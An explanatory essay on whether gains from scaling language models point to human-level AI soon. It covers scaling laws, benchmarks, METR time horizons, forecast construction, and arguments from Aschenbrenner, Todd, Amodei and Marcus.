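# Do recent gains from scaling language models show that human-level AI is near?

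## What scaling is, and what "human-level" and "near" mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do software agents that write code or carry out research tasks. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent paragraph. Hastings-Woodhouse writes in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that by 2025 the best models were beating human experts at some graduate-level science questions. In September 2026 OpenAI said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might have arrived, or be imminent, with its new model Astra.

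Over the same years, developers scaled their models up. Scaling means improving a model by using more compute, data and parameters. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it that determine how it responds. People who expect human-level AI soon often argue that more scaling has brought more ability and more scaling is coming, so the remaining gap should close. Whether that follows depends on what scaling reliably improves and what counts as closing the gap.

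### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It repeats this across billions or trillions of tokens.

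In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues to Musser that guessing the next word well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language also learns to do an open-ended range of other tasks.

After pretraining, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Behavior that earned reward becomes more likely. The method needs a grader and works best when the grade is indisputable, as when a program passes or fails its tests or a sum is right or wrong. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to grade because success is hard to define and slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes.

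Developers can also use more compute when the model answers a question. The model may write out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or make several attempts and keep the best. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, compared with about six in training, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 140 billion operations per token. Generating a hundred times as many tokens takes about a hundred times as much compute.

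"Scaling" can therefore refer to spending at any of these stages, and arguments about it often confuse them. Evidence that bigger pretraining runs now yield smaller gains would not show that scaling as a whole has stopped improving models. A jump in ability that came from reinforcement learning is also poor evidence for the old pretraining trend.

### What the scaling law predicts

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training, so lower is better. Each token in the text has a loss equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. A token the model gave a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, while one it gave 1% has a loss of 4.6.

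A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from model size, data and compute. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the predicted loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people's writing is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set how large those terms are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as the model and the data grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

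Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model only by using less data. Earlier advice was to use most of any increase in compute for a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model would be 5.5 times bigger and the dataset only 1.8 times bigger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion.

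For Chinchilla, the paper's own model, with 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), the formula gives a size term of about 0.08 and a data term of about 0.16. Adding the floor gives a predicted loss of 1.94. If compute increases tenfold under balanced growth, N and D each rise by the square root of ten, about 3.16. The size term shrinks to 0.68 of what it was and the data term to 0.72, so their sum falls from about 0.25 to 0.17. Ten times the compute therefore removes roughly 30% of the loss that can be removed.

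Total loss has fallen much less, from 1.94 to 1.86. The typical probability the model gives the right next token (a geometric average) has risen from about 14.4% to 15.5%, with a ceiling near 18.5%. The next tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining removable loss, and halving that loss takes about a hundred times the compute. Returns diminish smoothly, at a rate developers can forecast, which is why companies have been willing to pay for very large training runs before seeing the result.

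The fitted constants are less certain than the shape of the curve. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fit was off, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. Ten times the compute still removes about a third of the removable loss, so the worked example barely changes. But the best ratio of data to model size falls from about 70 tokens per parameter to about 20, which is the ratio Chinchilla used. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects to serve millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, since it costs less to run.

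The formula predicts loss and has no term for abilities such as writing a working program or noticing a flawed argument. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an older model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. Their formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss is lower by about 0.06, or half that much by the corrected fit. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic subjects, but nobody could have calculated that gain from the formula. Relating loss to ability requires a separate measurement, and getting from ability on tests to human-level work requires a further argument.

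The formula also assumes a fixed training method. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less compute, changes the constants. The formula covers only pretraining, not reinforcement learning or the compute used to answer questions.

### Benchmarks, time horizons and capability indexes

The simplest measure of ability is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Scores are easy to compare, but each benchmark is useful only over a narrow range of ability. Models all score near zero while a benchmark is too hard (or near 25% if they can guess among four options), and near the maximum once it becomes too easy. A one-point gain also doesn't always represent the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius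 do, which makes it hard to say whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The time horizon replaces the percentage with something more familiar, the length of a task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced it. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One takes a person three seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?). Another takes 56 minutes, and consists of writing a program that converts data from one format to another after working out the rules from examples. The longer ones include an eight-hour job speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks against the clock, and AI models then attempted the same ones. For each model the researchers fitted a curve:

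$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. This horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 and about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025.

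Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the factor is five, o3's 80% horizon was about 22 minutes. The curve relating success rate to task length is symmetrical in the logarithm of time, so o3 would also have about a 20% chance of completing a nine-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The AI usually finishes them much faster. The horizon doesn't mean the AI can do everything an employee does in two hours, because the tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the people being timed to a new hire or a freelancer with no background on the project. The 50% success rate is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks close to that length it always succeeded at about a third,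 always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

By spring 2026 the best models were too capable for the task set, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks.

A capability index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this when models have taken different but overlapping sets of tests. If one model has taken an easy exam and a medium one, and another has taken the medium exam and a hard one, the shared exam links all the results. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D (a different D from the one in the scaling law). It assumes that the score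 depends on the gap between C and D along an S-shaped curve, with a score of 50% when they are equal. The researchers then searched for the values of C and D that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the method, publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the index can combine many kinds of test because it is not tied to human working time, but that this also makes its scores harder to interpret than time horizons.

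A single number also hides specialization. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that ability does not really reduce to one quantity, and in their data some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. More importantly, no score on the index marks human level, so a forecaster who extends the line upward still has to decide which score would count as human-level.

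### Which threshold people are forecasting

Human-level AI means AI that is at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters use several similar thresholds, and the choice of threshold can change a forecast by many years.

AGI is the loosest term. OpenAI describes it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Agüera y Arcas and his co-author Peter Norvig judge it by generality instead of by how well it performs compared with humans. By that standard, a pocket calculator falls short because it is narrow, even though it is superhuman. In 2023 they declared that AGI had already arrived, because the first large language models were general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, holds that a truly intelligent machine should not have to read the whole internet to learn what it knows, a standard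 that current systems don't meet.

A more concrete test is whether AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. This excludes physical work, and counting only current jobs keeps the target fixed as new ones appear. But 99% is a demanding threshold, and a job is more than a set of separate tasks. An AI that does most of an accountant's work but fails unpredictably at the rest has not replaced the accountant.

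A still higher standard is AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". To meet it, a system has to equal the best mathematicians at mathematics and the best negotiators at negotiating, so matching a competent remote worker is not enough.

Transformative AI is a different threshold, defined by its effects on the world. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, has in mind AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Such effects might come before AI can do most office jobs if it proves exceptionally good at research, or well after if companies adopt it slowly or laboratories and factories cause delays.

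People who make the same predictions about AI can still name different years for its arrival. Suppose two people both expect AI to outperform humans at most paid computer work in 2029, to be able to replace nearly every remote worker in 2034, and the pace of technological progress to have doubled by 2041. Asked when "real AI" will arrive, one says 2029 and the other says 2041, because they mean different things by the term. A newspaper could present them as an optimist and a skeptic, even though they agree on what will happen and when.

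Ord thinks the vague terms can still be useful. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for walking into it, even though they will later argue about when they entered. In his view, AI is already in the haze at the cloud's edge, so the vagueness matters more now than it did ten years ago.

The meaning of "near" has also changed. The policy researcher Helen Toner has pointed out that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with "short timelines" expected human-level AI within ten to twenty years. Many people with long timelines now give that range. In the current debate, "near" means within a few years, roughly by the early 2030s.

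### What a forecast should contain

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, and a single year is a poor way to express such a forecast. The table shows a hypothetical one made at the end of 2026.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 9% | 15% |
| 2029 | 10% | 25% |
| 2030 | 8% | 33% |
| 2031 | 6% | 39% |
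| 2032 | 5% | 44% |
| 2033 | 4% | 48% |
| 2034 | 3% | 51% |
| 2035–2044 | 19% | 70% |
| 2045–2059 | 14% | 84% |
| 2060–2079 | 8% | 92% |
| Later or never | 8% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2029. The median is the year by which the chance reaches one half, here 2034. The median is later because the forecast is skewed. The milestone cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed almost indefinitely, so the probabilities bunch up early and trail off for decades. The 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, here from 2028 to the 2070s, and the forecaster gives a one in five chance that the true date lies outside it.

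The table gives a 75% chance that nothing will have happened by the end of 2029, though someone who hears "2029" from this forecaster will probably take it as a prediction for that year. The same table supports both "there is a one-in-three chance of this by the end of 2030, so prepare now" and "it is twice as likely to come after 2030 as before". Ord suspects that much of the public quarrel comes from such differences in emphasis, with worried people stressing the early years because so much is at stake in them and more cautious people stressing where most of the probability lies.

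Forecasts like this are usually judged by calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. A forecaster is overconfident if their range is too narrow, or their probability too close to 0 or 1, for the evidence they have.

One outcome rarely shows how good a forecaster is. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a forecast whose 20th and 80th percentiles for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 were 15 and 40 hours. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss a 60% interval like this 40% of the time. Forecasts of human-level AI are even harder to score, because it will arrive at most once. Until then, we can only judge forecasters by their record on smaller questions, such as next year's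 benchmark results, and hope that skill on those carries over.

### The question

Do the gains from scaling up language models give good reason to expect AI at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive work within a few years? Some researchers and company leaders say yes, because the trends are steep, the money for more scaling is committed, and AI has begun to speed up its own development. Others think language models will fall short because they lack something that scaling will not supply, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. A third group expects AI to reach this level eventually, but not for decades, because real work is messier than tests and the economy changes slowly. Still others think the evidence cannot support a confident answer either way, and that anyone who predicts a narrow range of years is claiming to know more than they do.

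## The case that human-level AI is near

### The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4

GPT-4's abilities shocked many people when OpenAI released the model in March 2023, and its scores on two exams help explain why. One was MMLU, the multiple-choice test on which Chinchilla had beaten Gopher. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, which covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Versions of GPT-3 with up to 13 billion parameters scored about 25%, no better than guessing, while the largest, with 175 billion, scored 43.9%. People recruited online, with no special training, scored 34.5%, and the researchers estimated, partly by guesswork, that experts in each subject would average 89.8%.

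OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. On a simulated version of the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, GPT-3.5 scored 213 out of 400, around the 10th percentile of test takers, and GPT-4 scored 298, which OpenAI placed around the 90th. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues describe how they ran the bar exam test in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024). They also tested a version of GPT-3 on the multiple-choice half.

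| | MMLU | Bar exam, multiple choice | Bar exam, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 43.9% | 34.2% | no score |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.0% | 45.1% | 213 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 75.7% | 298 |
| People | 89.8% (experts, estimated) | 68.0% (average test taker) | 270 (passes in most states that use the exam) |

Shortly after training began, OpenAI also accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Its forecast of how often GPT-4 would solve short programming problems, excluding the 15 hardest, was almost as accurate. GPT-4's exam ability seemed to come mainly from pretraining, since it did about equally well on multiple-choice questions before and after training on human feedback. These results made the jump look like a product of scale. But OpenAI kept the model's size, training compute and methods secret, so outsiders could only estimate how much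 of the jump came from scale.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's reported 90th percentile probably came from the wrong comparison group. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and the figure matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than usual test takers. GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile of July test takers, the 62nd of first-time test takers, and the 45th of those who passed. On the essays alone, it scored at the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers and the 15th of those who passed.

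Even the essay marks are doubtful. Katz and colleagues graded the essays without the official rubric or the training that bar examiners get. They compared the essays with sample answers from successful candidates, and nobody knew what marks those samples had received.

Most of the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 remains when the models are compared with first-time takers, rising from about the 2nd percentile to the 62nd. Martínez also ran the multiple-choice section 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, almost exactly the original figure. GPT-4 earned 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for the essays. If stricter graders had taken away 28 essay points, it would have been near the 4th percentile of first-time takers on the essays but would still have passed with 270.

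GPT-4 did not score higher than nine in ten aspiring lawyers, though, and it did worst on the writing, which is closer to what lawyers do than multiple-choice questions are. The result is good evidence that models were improving fast, but much weaker evidence about how far they were from human-level AI.

### The argument in four premises

To get from a jump like this to human-level AI within a few years, a person has to accept four things:

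1. The inputs to AI (compute, data and research effort) will keep growing quickly for several more years.
2. Growth in those inputs will keep producing growth in ability.
3. The gap between the best models and human-level AI is small compared with the jumps models have already made.
4. No missing ingredient blocks the way. Whatever human-level work requires, developers can get it from more of the same inputs and the kind of new methods they regularly find.

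Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. Compute could keep growing while each increase adds less ability. Ability could keep growing, but the threshold for human-level AI could be very far off. Or models could keep improving at everything developers know how to train and still lack something that most jobs need.

The four premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four about a 41% chance. The chance of human-level AI arriving soon could be higher than that, because it might also come from something else, such as a new kind of system that owes little to language models. But a person can find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion is less likely than not.

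Advocates emphasize different parts of the argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, estimates how fast inputs are growing and uses an analogy to convey the size of the gap. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, focuses on how inputs turn into ability and how new methods make up for the weaknesses of old ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is best known for concluding that human-level AI is near and for predicting when it will arrive.

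### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner published *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing a developer does with the efficiency of its methods. A training run ten times as large counts as one order of magnitude, and so does a method that reaches the same ability with a tenth of the compute.

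He starts with the past. Estimates from Epoch AI put GPT-2's training at about 4 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4's at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, an increase of roughly three and a half to four orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner adds one or two for better methods, which makes 4.5 to 6 in all. For the future, he expects compute and methods each to contribute about half an order of magnitude a year:

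$$(0.5 + 0.5) \times 5 \text{ years} = 5 \text{ orders of magnitude, or a factor of } 100{,}000$$

He calls this a four-year period, which would give only four, but GPT-4's release and the end of 2027 are nearly five years apart. His best guess is five, within a range of three to six. By the end of 2027, then, the best models should exceed GPT-4 in effective compute by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2.

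Aschenbrenner turns this into a forecast of ability by likening GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He expects another jump of the same size to lead to something like an expert with a PhD. He calls it "strikingly plausible" that AI could handle an AI researcher's or engineer's job by 2027.

The comparison with school grades is the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's case. Equal steps in compute need not produce equal steps up a school system, and as Lewis argues, measures of AI ability have no equal units to begin with. GPT-4 also didn't fit any one grade. It got the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in biology, but it was below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and its mark in English literature was no better than GPT-3.5's. Aschenbrenner admits that the comparison is "highly imperfect", but his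 predicted date depends on it. By the scaling law, five more orders of magnitude of effective compute would remove more than four-fifths of the removable pretraining loss, but nobody can calculate from that whether the resulting model could do a researcher's job.

Aschenbrenner has a better answer to the worry about missing ingredients. He thinks models like GPT-4 had more ability than they could use, because they had no long-term memory, could not operate a computer the way an office worker does, and had to answer without working through the problem first. He calls removing such handicaps "unhobbling", and there was already evidence that it worked. On a set of agent tasks from METR, GPT-4's success rate rose from 5% for the base model to 20% with the further training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with later training and better tools.

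He expected the largest gains to come from giving models more time to think. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of thought for a person thinking at 100 tokens a minute. A model that could use millions of tokens would do the equivalent of months of work, using about four orders of magnitude more compute per answer. Researchers studying the board game Hex had found that 1.2 extra orders of magnitude of compute during play could replace one order of magnitude in training. If the same ratio held for language models, four extra orders of magnitude of compute per answer could replace about three in training.

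All of this supports the idea that some apparent limits were superficial, but it doesn't show that every limit is. Aschenbrenner notes that developers were running out of text, which could have stopped the trend. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public copy of the web contained about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out", but he expected developers to find a way around the shortage, perhaps by letting models practice on problems and learn from their successes. DeepMind's AlphaGo had done something similar when it became superhuman at Go by playing against itself.

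### Todd's four drivers

By the following spring, developers had a working method of that kind. In *The case for AGI by 2030*, written that March, Todd (2025) named it as one of four drivers of progress, alongside pretraining, computation at answer time and agent software. He argued that all four could continue until at least 2028.

Todd's numbers for pretraining are close to Aschenbrenner's. Training compute had been growing more than fourfold a year, and better methods were making each unit of compute about three times as effective each year, so effective compute was growing about twelvefold a year. At that rate, it would grow about 250,000-fold in five years. Todd puts the increase from GPT-4 to a model of 2028 at 300,000-fold, the same as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A training run of that size might cost $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay out of a year's profits.

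Reinforcement learning produced the most striking recent results. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer but other people mostly can't, even with half an hour on Google. In 2023, GPT-4 did slightly better on it than guessing. In late 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn another of its models, GPT-4o, into o1, which scored 70%, about the same as the PhDs. Developers also seemed to have plenty of room to scale up reinforcement learning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had reproduced many of o1's results with about $1 million of compute for the reinforcement learning stage, and the leading companies could afford a thousand times as much.

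The method also eased the data shortage. A developer can give a model 100,000 math problems, keep the solutions that reach the right answer, and train the next model on them. That model can solve harder problems, and its correct solutions become the next round of training data. Todd expected the approach to work to some degree, but more slowly, in areas such as business strategy and writing, where answers are hard to check. He called it a crucial question how well the approach would work there.

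Better reasoning let models use more computation when answering a question. Todd estimated that GPT-4o could reason usefully for the equivalent of about a minute of human thought, and o1 for about an hour, based on how many tokens a person could produce in that time. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as it reasoned for up to 100 times longer than normal.

The fourth driver, agent software, gives a model tools, a memory and a repeated cycle of planning and acting. Todd uses simple arithmetic to explain why agents might improve suddenly. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete the task about 82% of the time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems that typically take a person about an hour. Simple agents built on GPT-4 solved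 about 20% of them, those built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50%, and those built on OpenAI's o3 reportedly solved over 70%.

The four drivers partly depend on one another. The other three build on pretraining, and all four compete for the same chips. When Todd updated the article in October 2026 as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, pretraining was growing more slowly because companies had found better uses for their compute. Reinforcement learning had grown so quickly partly because it started as a tiny fraction of training compute. It now takes up more than half, so from here it can't grow much faster than the total.

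Todd replies that researchers will find another driver of progress. When pretraining seemed to be slowing in 2024, reasoning models took over, and he thinks something like this has happened every one or two years. He attributes the pattern not to luck but to researchers, who can tell when a method is running out and start looking for the next one. This is a more careful defense of the claim that no missing ingredient blocks human-level AI, because it allows that current models learn poorly from small amounts of data and don't keep learning on the job, as long as someone finds a method that deals with these weaknesses in time. But he is generalizing from a handful of cases, and the next weakness may be harder to fix than the last.

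Todd and Aschenbrenner also point out how often skeptics have been wrong. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. GPT-4 could answer that question easily. In January 2023, just after GPT-3.5 got a D on his midterm exam, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got one about two months later. After cases like these, it is reasonable to distrust anyone who declares an ordinary task permanently out of reach. The cases are weaker evidence that no barrier exists, because each rules out only one supposed barrier, and both writers were looking for failed predictions.

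Progress on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, came from both scale and new methods. The benchmark's creators wrote in 2021 that making models bigger would not be a practical way to solve it and that researchers would probably need new algorithms. The best score then rose from about 5% to 50% in roughly a year, which Aschenbrenner counts as another case of skeptics being wrong. But Google's Minerva, the model that reached 50%, answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer, and models in general had begun to write out their reasoning. This fits Todd's version of the argument better than the view that bigger models are enough.

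Todd estimates the remaining gap from measured trends instead of school grades. He extended METR's time horizon trend to the end of 2028, which would have AI doing software and AI research tasks that take people several weeks. Task length is a firmer unit than school grades, but the tasks come from a narrow range of work, and Todd acknowledged that most jobs involve long, poorly defined projects that are hard to train for. He thought company leaders were probably too optimistic and claimed only a "significant probability" of AGI by 2030. Todd reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that all four drivers have kept working so far and that about half of his figures for the end of 2026 were too low.

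### Amodei's dates

In January 2025 Amodei said he was "more confident than I've ever been that we're close to powerful capabilities", which he put two to three years away. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made similar statements that month. In a statement Anthropic published in February, around the time of the Paris AI summit, Amodei wrote that AI systems would resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected this "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

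"Almost certainly no later than 2030" is a much bolder claim than "possibly" by 2027. Someone who thinks an event has a 20% chance can fairly say it will "possibly" happen, and 2027 passing without it would hardly count against them. But if "almost certainly" means 95%, and the forecast rests on the four premises, each premise needs a probability of nearly 99%, including the one about missing ingredients. Even Aschenbrenner, who is not a cautious forecaster, warned that his error bars were large and that progress could stall.

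By January 2026 Amodei was saying that if the exponential trend continues, it can't be more than a few years before AI is better than people at essentially everything. This conditional claim is easier to defend because it leaves open whether the trend will continue. But it still assumes that a trend in the areas researchers have measured will extend to essentially everything.

Company leaders see new models before the public does, so their forecasts deserve attention. But they also need investors to believe in what those models will become, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than data and arguments that anyone can check.

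### The argument from ignorance

Another argument, common in online debates, needs much less evidence. People who make it are right that nobody knows how much more compute or ability it will take to reach human level, and that the threshold could therefore be close. But it doesn't follow, as they conclude, that there must be a large chance of crossing it within about five years.

A forecaster with no evidence about when human-level AI will arrive could estimate its probability in several ways. Spreading the probability evenly over the next hundred years gives a 5% chance of arrival in the next five. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of something that has never happened before, gives about 7% if every year since AI research began in 1956 counts as a failed attempt. A third forecaster might think that arrival between one and ten years from now is as likely as arrival between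 ten and a hundred. Spreading the probability evenly over the logarithm of the waiting time, which fits that view, gives 35%.

All three forecasters admit ignorance, and their probabilities differ by a factor of seven, with none above one half. A forecaster who starts from ignorance and arrives at a high probability does so because of how they chose to spread probability across the possibilities. But ignorance can't justify a probability close to zero either, because that would require knowing that the threshold is far away.

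Aschenbrenner makes a stronger version of the argument. He used to think that uncertainty about AGI should spread the forecast across many decades. He changed his mind because he now thinks the uncertainty is about how many orders of magnitude of effective compute AGI requires, and developers are adding those unusually fast. They can't keep up the pace for long. He expected the largest computing clusters to cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and spending could not go much higher. Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips, delivered only 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude per decade even in its best years.

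Suppose the threshold for human-level AI is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 20 orders of magnitude above GPT-4. There is then a 25% chance that it lies within the five orders of magnitude that Aschenbrenner expected by the end of 2027. There is also a 25% chance that it lies within the next five, but those would take 33 to 50 years at the pace of Moore's law. The most likely year for reaching the threshold therefore falls in the early period of rapid growth.

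The overall chance of early arrival depends on the width of the range, which nobody knows. If the range covers only 10 orders of magnitude, the chance by the end of 2027 is 50%, and if it covers 40, the chance is 12.5%. These figures assume that enough effective compute would produce human-level AI, so any chance that something else is needed lowers them. Aschenbrenner himself concludes only that the most likely year should be late in this decade or so, and that people can reasonably disagree about the median.

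In his October 2026 update, Todd says it is "clearly overconfident" to put the chance of AGI before 2030 below 10%. That is a reasonable minimum, because inputs are growing fast toward a threshold whose position nobody knows. He also gives very roughly a 40% chance to a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years, but says the figure can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so it could be as low as 15%. Uncertainty about the threshold isn't enough to justify 40% over 15%. For that, he needs evidence that the remaining gap is small and that developers can supply whatever models still lack.

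## The case that language models will stop short of human level

Many AI researchers doubt that more scaling will produce human-level AI. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield artificial general intelligence, 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

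The survey question did not mention time, so that figure does not show that AGI is far away, though people often cite it as if it did. Someone who expected AGI in 2029 from current methods plus one new idea could have answered "very unlikely", and so could someone who expected it in 2100. Respondents also had to decide what counted as a current approach. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, only about six months before the survey came out. A respondent who considered only larger pretraining runs was answering a narrower question than one who also considered reinforcement learning and agents.

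The percentage also doesn't say what the respondents thought was missing. The critics who have explained their doubts most fully disagree about that.

### Marcus on generalizing beyond the training data

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that language models approximate the function of how people use language, which is not the same as learning it. He has made this point since 1998, when he tested the small neural networks of the time on tasks such as copying a number. He trained a network only on even numbers written in binary, which always end in 0. The network learned that the last digit of the answer is always 0, so it failed on odd numbers. A person who sees that 2 maps to 2 and 10 maps to 10 will guess that 7 maps to 7.

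Researchers call it distribution shift when a system is given cases unlike those in its training data. Marcus thinks a huge training set hides this problem because most questions resemble something in it. More data reduces the number of unfamiliar cases, but a model will still be unreliable on those that remain.

He therefore predicted that larger models would go on making elementary mistakes. In February 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put roughly half a trillion dollars into scaling without getting AGI. That was true, but someone who expected AGI in 2028 would also have predicted no AGI by early 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August, Marcus reported in *GPT-5 overdue overhyped and underwhelming* that the problems he had described for 25 years remained.

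Marcus was friendlier about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The forum user gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes him calling it "pretty impressive" and probably a real advance. He also felt vindicated, because he had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as neural networks, and Astra was writing out symbolic models of the problems it faced. His opponents can reply that a language model learned to do this, as they had predicted. Either way, the ability arrived without a long detour, which matters more for a forecast than who gets the credit.

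Marcus (2026) still thinks language models are unreliable. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, a November post mostly about the industry's finances, he says that they follow instructions poorly, and he points to studies finding little return on companies' AI spending and to firms that rehired people after making big claims for AI. This evidence suggests that AI has disappointed some buyers, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a permanent limit or a fault that the next model will fix. It would help if critics named an error rate, on a stated kind of work, that they expect language models never to reach, because otherwise any remaining mistake can count in the critics' favor.

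Marcus doesn't think AGI is impossible. At an event covered in Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argued that language models will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised, but that AGI could.

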